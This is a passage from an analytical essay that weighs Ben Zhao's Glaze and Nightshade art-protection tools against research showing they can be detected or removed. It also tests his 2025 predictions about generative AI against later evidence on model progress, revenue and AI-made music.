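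cost of screening + expected damage > price of the licences.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a company wants 10 million pictures and could license them for 10 cents each, or $1 million. Screening scraped pictures costs a tenth of a cent each, or $10,000. If there is a one in ten chance that some poison gets through and ruins a $5 million training run, the expected damage is $500,000. The total expected cost of scraping is then $510,000, so the company scrapes. If the chance rises to one in five, that total rises to $1.01 million, and licensing is slightly cheaper.

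This idea is cleverer than simple sabotage because it doesn't require artists to catch anyone. It could also protect artists who have never heard of Nightshade, since a company that can't tell poisoned pictures from clean ones has to be wary of scraping any of them. Court cases and poisoning would reinforce each other, because the risk of being sued also makes scraping less worthwhile.

Even if poisoning works, it may not lead companies to license art, because they can use pictures that are in the public domain or that they already have. Poisoning might then keep artists' new work out of models, which many of them would welcome, without earning them anything. The comparison between scraping and licensing costs also means little to someone like Heft, who spent ten dollars and was never going to buy 12 million licences. Artists need Glaze, not poisoning, to protect their work from people like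 him.

### Whether the tools work

Zhao's proposal depends on poison being hard to detect and remove. *LightShed*, by Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), is strong evidence that Nightshade's poison is not. In their tests, their software flagged 99.98% of the Nightshade images and no clean ones.

In a collection with a million Nightshade images, a detector that good would miss about 200. By Zhao's estimate, that could be enough to corrupt one concept, but only if nearly all of them targeted the same one. In the illustration above, if screening cut the chance of a ruined training run from one in ten to one in a thousand, scraping would cost about $15,000 in total. Artists would then have to license their pictures for less than a sixth of a cent each to compete.

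If a company detected poisoned pictures and discarded them, the artists would at least get the opt-out they wanted. But LightShed can also clean the pictures, so a company could still use them. Whether any company does this is unknown. It is also hard to know how much Nightshade has harmed commercial models, because a company with a damaged model would have little reason to disclose it. Because companies are so secretive, artists can't prove that a company ignored their opt-out, and Zhao can't show that his alternative works.

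Hönig, Rando and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind had already tested Glaze and similar tools in 2024. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* reports that people could bypass all of them with little effort and convincingly imitate an artist's style, and concludes that the tools give artists a false sense of security. Google makes image generators, so it has an interest in the result, but LightShed, a paper by university researchers, reached a similar conclusion a year later.

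Zhao replies that security tools don't need to be perfect to be worth using. Most computer security works this way. Firewalls and spam filters fail regularly, but people are still better off with them, partly because many attackers give up at the first obstacle. His lab has also kept revising Glaze. Shan and colleagues say version 2.1 includes changes to resist a new attack.

However, a firewall's maker can fix a weakness and protect its customers from then on, while an artist who posted a picture with an older version of Glaze can't update the copies that other people have already saved. Anyone with a copy can wait for a better way to remove the protection, so the picture has to withstand every later attack. Glaze's website warns that it is not a permanent solution and that future techniques may leave previously protected art exposed.

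The harm from false security depends on what artists would do without Glaze. Someone who would have kept a picture offline but posts it because of Glaze may well end up worse off. But many illustrators have to post their work because that is how clients find them. Without Glaze they would often have no protection at all, so a tool that stops only careless imitators is still worth a few minutes of computing time. That benefit will shrink if removing the protection becomes as easy as scraping Cara was for a beginner with an AI assistant.

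The researchers who broke the tools mostly want better ones. Foerster said in the University of Cambridge's announcement that artists "are still at risk" and that she hoped to work with others on stronger defences. Her co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi called the work a chance to "co-evolve defenses". They disagree with Zhao about how well his software works but share his aim of protecting artists who haven't consented.

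OpenAI objects to the aim itself and has described data poisoning as a type of "abuse". The word is hard to justify when the company has copied a picture against its owner's wishes, since Nightshade doesn't affect anyone who leaves the picture alone. It fits better when the poison reaches someone else, such as a university researcher who trains on a public collection without knowing that an artist objected. Nightshade affects both in the same way. If OpenAI's crawler still obeys robots.txt, as it did in the tests Zhao helped to run, it won't collect poisoned pictures from any site that uses the file to block it.

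## His claim that generative AI is overhyped, set against the record

In the January 2025 interview in which he called opt-outs toothless, Zhao also made four predictions about generative AI that people can now check:

- AI companies had nearly run out of training data, so their models would stop improving.
- Revenue from the models would never come close to what investors had put in.
- The models would not produce whole films, series or books that people value.
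- The AI bubble was already bursting.

The episode's description on Metacast, a podcast app, presents the last of these as the big news. A few months earlier, in an interview published in March 2025, Zhao had told Chicago magazine that generative AI was "the most useless of AI things".

Zhao granted that generative AI had some uses, including chatbots and some scientific work. He didn't mean his claim quite literally, and he was comparing generative AI with kinds of AI he prefers. On the University of Chicago podcast in August 2024, he said he hoped that in two or three years everyone would be talking about robots that do dangerous and backbreaking jobs.

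### Training data and progress

Zhao had already made the argument about data on that podcast. He said that the first 80% of a computing problem is fairly easy and the last few per cent are extremely hard. Each small gain in a language model's accuracy, he said, takes three, five or ten times more training data, and "there's just not that much data in the world". He concluded that the models were reaching their peak.

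This forecast failed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In March 2025, two months after the radio interview, that length was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks involve software, but progress in mathematics is at least as striking. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025.

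Many others were making similar arguments in January 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, argued in Fortune (2025) that adding more data and chips was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Futurism cited a survey of 475 AI researchers who thought the current approach was very unlikely to get there, and noted that Bill Gates had talked of a plateau as early as 2023. But Marcus was criticizing one method, which can fall short of general intelligence and still produce better models every year, and which developers can change. Zhao inferred a limit on the whole technology from a shortage of one input.

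Developers got round the shortage partly by having models generate their own training material. A model attempts a maths problem or programming task many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The number of new attempts is limited only by what the developer will pay for. Developers also let finished models work for longer on each question. At the TED AI conference in October 2024, where Zhao recorded his own talk, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described an early sign of how much this could help. He said that letting a poker program spend 20 seconds on each hand had improved it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

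Progress has sped up even in pretraining, the stage of training that depends most on existing text. In this stage, a model learns to predict text, and developers track its average error, called the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published a record of its models' loss on unseen company code. METR used those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Both the usual formulas and Zhao's argument would suggest a slowdown.

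He may still have a point about art, since no program can check a painting the way it can check a proof. But developers can train models on people's ratings instead, and METR found that models were also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

Zhao also told Chicago magazine that a chatbot "literally does not know anything". The article's explanation was that a model fed all the answers on the internet will easily produce compelling ones. That can't explain a proof of something nobody had proved before, because the answer wasn't on the internet. Philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether the model knows anything, but a sceptical answer wouldn't make the forecast any more accurate.

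His more recent statements have a different tone. In a 2026 University of Chicago article, he said AI's continued development "is poised to change society in ways few of us can predict". He begins his abstract for the September 2026 talk, published by IEEE, by saying that generative AI is rapidly reshaping the world. A technology that had stopped improving seems unlikely to do either, but Zhao doesn't seem to have publicly withdrawn or revised what he said in 2025.

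### Revenue, repayment and share prices

Zhao mixes up three questions in his financial forecasts: whether AI companies earn a lot, whether they will earn enough to repay the investment, and whether investors are paying too much for their shares.

In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would finish the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. Customers don't pay that much for something useless. But in the same post he put OpenAI's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue. Zhao was right about the size of the gap at that point. It is less certain that revenue will "never" close it, because OpenAI was growing quickly. Altman expected hundreds of billions a year by 2030, though he was also raising money and had good reason to sound confident.

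Some of a company's revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, so only the rest can repay its investment. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres whose chips last five years, and running costs take half its revenue. It needs $40 billion of revenue a year to get its money back. With $20 billion a year, it would still lose half of the $100 billion. Zhao's second forecast is therefore still open. Better models attract customers, but they don't settle the question, because competitors have better models too and each company has to keep spending on the next one.

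In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Jon Bateman asked a financial critic of the industry whether believing in a bubble means believing that the technology is bad. It doesn't, because investors can pay far too much for shares in a company with an excellent product. Zhao's mistake about capability therefore doesn't show that the industry's shares are a good buy.

The Bank of England has also warned that AI borrowing is adding to the risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on its chips. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank still considered share prices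 "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and they depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

This supports Zhao's suspicion that investors have got carried away, but not his claim that the bubble was bursting in January 2025. Almost two years later, lenders were still financing the data centres, and Anthropic had filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Because his claim was about timing, a crash in 2027 would not make it correct.

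### Who wants AI-made work

The best evidence on whether people value what the models make comes from music, because the French streaming service Deezer labels fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer was receiving 50,000 of them a day in November 2025 (Time, 2026) and nearly 75,000 by April 2026 (Lovelace, *Creators' hero unveils ethical tech venture in fight to preserve human creativity*, 2026). In October, Deezer put the figure at nearly 90,000 (*AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). Yet AI tracks made up only 1–3% of streams in both April and October.

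Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations, which must lower their share of streams. Scammers raise it by using bots to play their own tracks and collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85% of AI tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI music accounts for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

Zhao's lab reached a similar figure for Spotify, which doesn't keep AI music out of its recommendations. Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, matched Spotify's catalogue against Deezer's labels and identified 40.7 million tracks released since January 2024 as human or AI. They estimated that AI music earned about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties from January to May 2026. Almost 93% of AI tracks got fewer than 1,000 plays in those five months, though so did 67.5% of human ones. The difference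 in listener loyalty may be more telling. After a musician's first big hit, the typical daily plays of their later tracks were 16 times those of their earlier ones for human musicians, but only five times for AI musicians.

The lab has some stake in these results because it built Quicksilver, a free program that detects AI music, and Zhao told Lovelace that he was interested in selling licences to companies to fund his nonprofit. The researchers worked from a copy of Spotify's catalogue data released by Anna's Archive, best known as a pirate library. That is a slightly awkward source for a lab that campaigns against scraping, but they took only information about the songs because they thought downloading the music would probably infringe artists' copyright.

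Some of the lab's findings count against Zhao's claim. In the latest month the researchers examined, AI musicians released 8,475 tracks that reached at least 6,000 plays a month. Human musicians averaged about 72,000 such tracks a month in late 2025, so AI was already producing more than a tenth as many. Slime Dot, an AI avatar presented as an R&B singer, has more than 100,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, according to 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In*. GQ interviewed the avatar as a real person.

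Zhao told Lovelace that he heard some songs on the radio during a family holiday in Italy and downloaded them when he got home, presumably because he liked them. Then he became suspicious, checked, and found that AI had made them. He called it "a wake-up call, understanding how far they've come".

His experience fits the research of Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe at the University of Dayton. In their studies, 88% of people said they preferred human-made music, but within a minute of listening they rated an AI song as highly as one labelled human-made. They were still 15–25% less willing to endorse it. DW reports that some other studies found listeners liked certain kinds of music less when they knew AI had made it, while others found no bias. Zhao therefore has a weak case if he means that people can't enjoy what the models make, and a stronger one if he means that many of them care who made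 it.

His forecast was about films, series and books, though, and nobody seems to publish figures like Deezer's for those. Wu and colleagues mention AI books flooding Amazon, but this doesn't show how many people read them. A good AI-generated song also doesn't prove much about AI-generated novels, since a song lasts three minutes and a novel has to hold together for hundreds of pages. Zhao may still be right about these forms, but his confidence came partly from the mistaken belief that the models were near their peak.

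### How something useless could destroy careers

Zhao argues that generative AI can put artists out of work even if it is useless, because a cheap imitation can lower the price of human work without being any good. He adds that the harm is happening now, so it matters regardless of whether the bubble bursts.

The first part works well for ordinary commissions. Suppose a self-published author would pay an illustrator $400 for a cover, and a generator makes one half as good for almost nothing. Many authors will take the worse cover, and the illustrator has to accept less money or lose the job. But the generator was useful to the author, so to be consistent, Zhao has to drop "useless" for a milder claim, such as that the pictures are worse than the ones they replace.

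A truly useless tool could still cost artists their jobs if a studio believed the hype and laid them off before discovering that the software can't do the work. The Animation Guild's president described something like this when she told California legislators about small crews fixing unusable AI material. But a studio that finds its tools useless should eventually want its artists back, so the damage would last only if managers refused to admit the mistake or the tools could do some of the job.

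In music, a flood of bad work can also pay for itself with hardly any audience. Wu and colleagues put the cost of generating and distributing an AI track at about two cents, or $126 a year for 6,000 of them, so a single track that earns $200 covers the cost of them all. They compare the business to email spam, which is profitable even though almost nobody wants it. There is also little to stop it. When the researchers submitted eight AI songs to five distributors that say they don't allow them, four approved all eight.

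The harm from this flood is easy to exaggerate, however. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify and several other services divide royalties by each artist's share of total streams. Every play of an AI track therefore takes a little from everyone else, and in February 2026 artists' groups complained in an open letter that AI content was diluting musicians' royalties. At 0.3% of total streams, AI tracks cost a musician who would otherwise have earned $1,000 about $3. Impersonation is probably a more serious problem for those it affects. Time reported that Sony Music had asked for the removal of more than 135,000 AI songs that imitated its artists.

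The second part of Zhao's answer is right. An illustrator who has left the profession gets nothing back when an AI company's shares fall. Bankruptcy also wouldn't remove models people have already downloaded, so anyone could go on using them to copy an artist's style.

But his warning about jobs is more serious because his forecast failed. On the 2024 podcast he expected people to notice the models' limits within a couple of years and adjust how they used them, and he thought everyone would be better off without the hype. If he had been right, artists could have waited for their clients to come back. If the models keep improving, more of those clients will be satisfied with the output, and artists will need protection that doesn't depend on the technology being bad. In Lovelace's March 2026 interview, *Meet the computer scientist seeking to save human creativity*, Zhao no longer sounded as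 though he expected the problem to go away. He feared "a dark world where we're just consuming regurgitated content" for the rest of our lives.

### What he says about his own profession

Zhao blames computer scientists as well as companies. "This generation of computer scientists failed because we didn't study ethics," he told Dang. He said too many people in big technology companies care only about money or the "future of AI" and forget the artists who are losing their jobs now.

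In the abstract for his September talk, he blamed economic motives for shaping what people hear about AI. He had explained on the podcast that AI companies have to release a better model every six months or so, or the investors backing them with billions of dollars will lose interest. That gives executives a reason to exaggerate progress and play down problems. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. The companies that said their models would keep improving stood to gain from saying so, and they were right. Claims from interested parties are best checked against evidence that doesn't depend on their word, such as METR's tests or a mathematical proof that anyone can check.

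His remark about ethics is harder to reconcile with other comments he made on the podcast. He said that many employees of large technology companies agree with him, that his talks at AI companies had received very positive responses, and that some of the employees who agree with him don't feel able to speak against their employers. If so, they already know what they think is right, and an ethics course wouldn't make it safer for them to say it.
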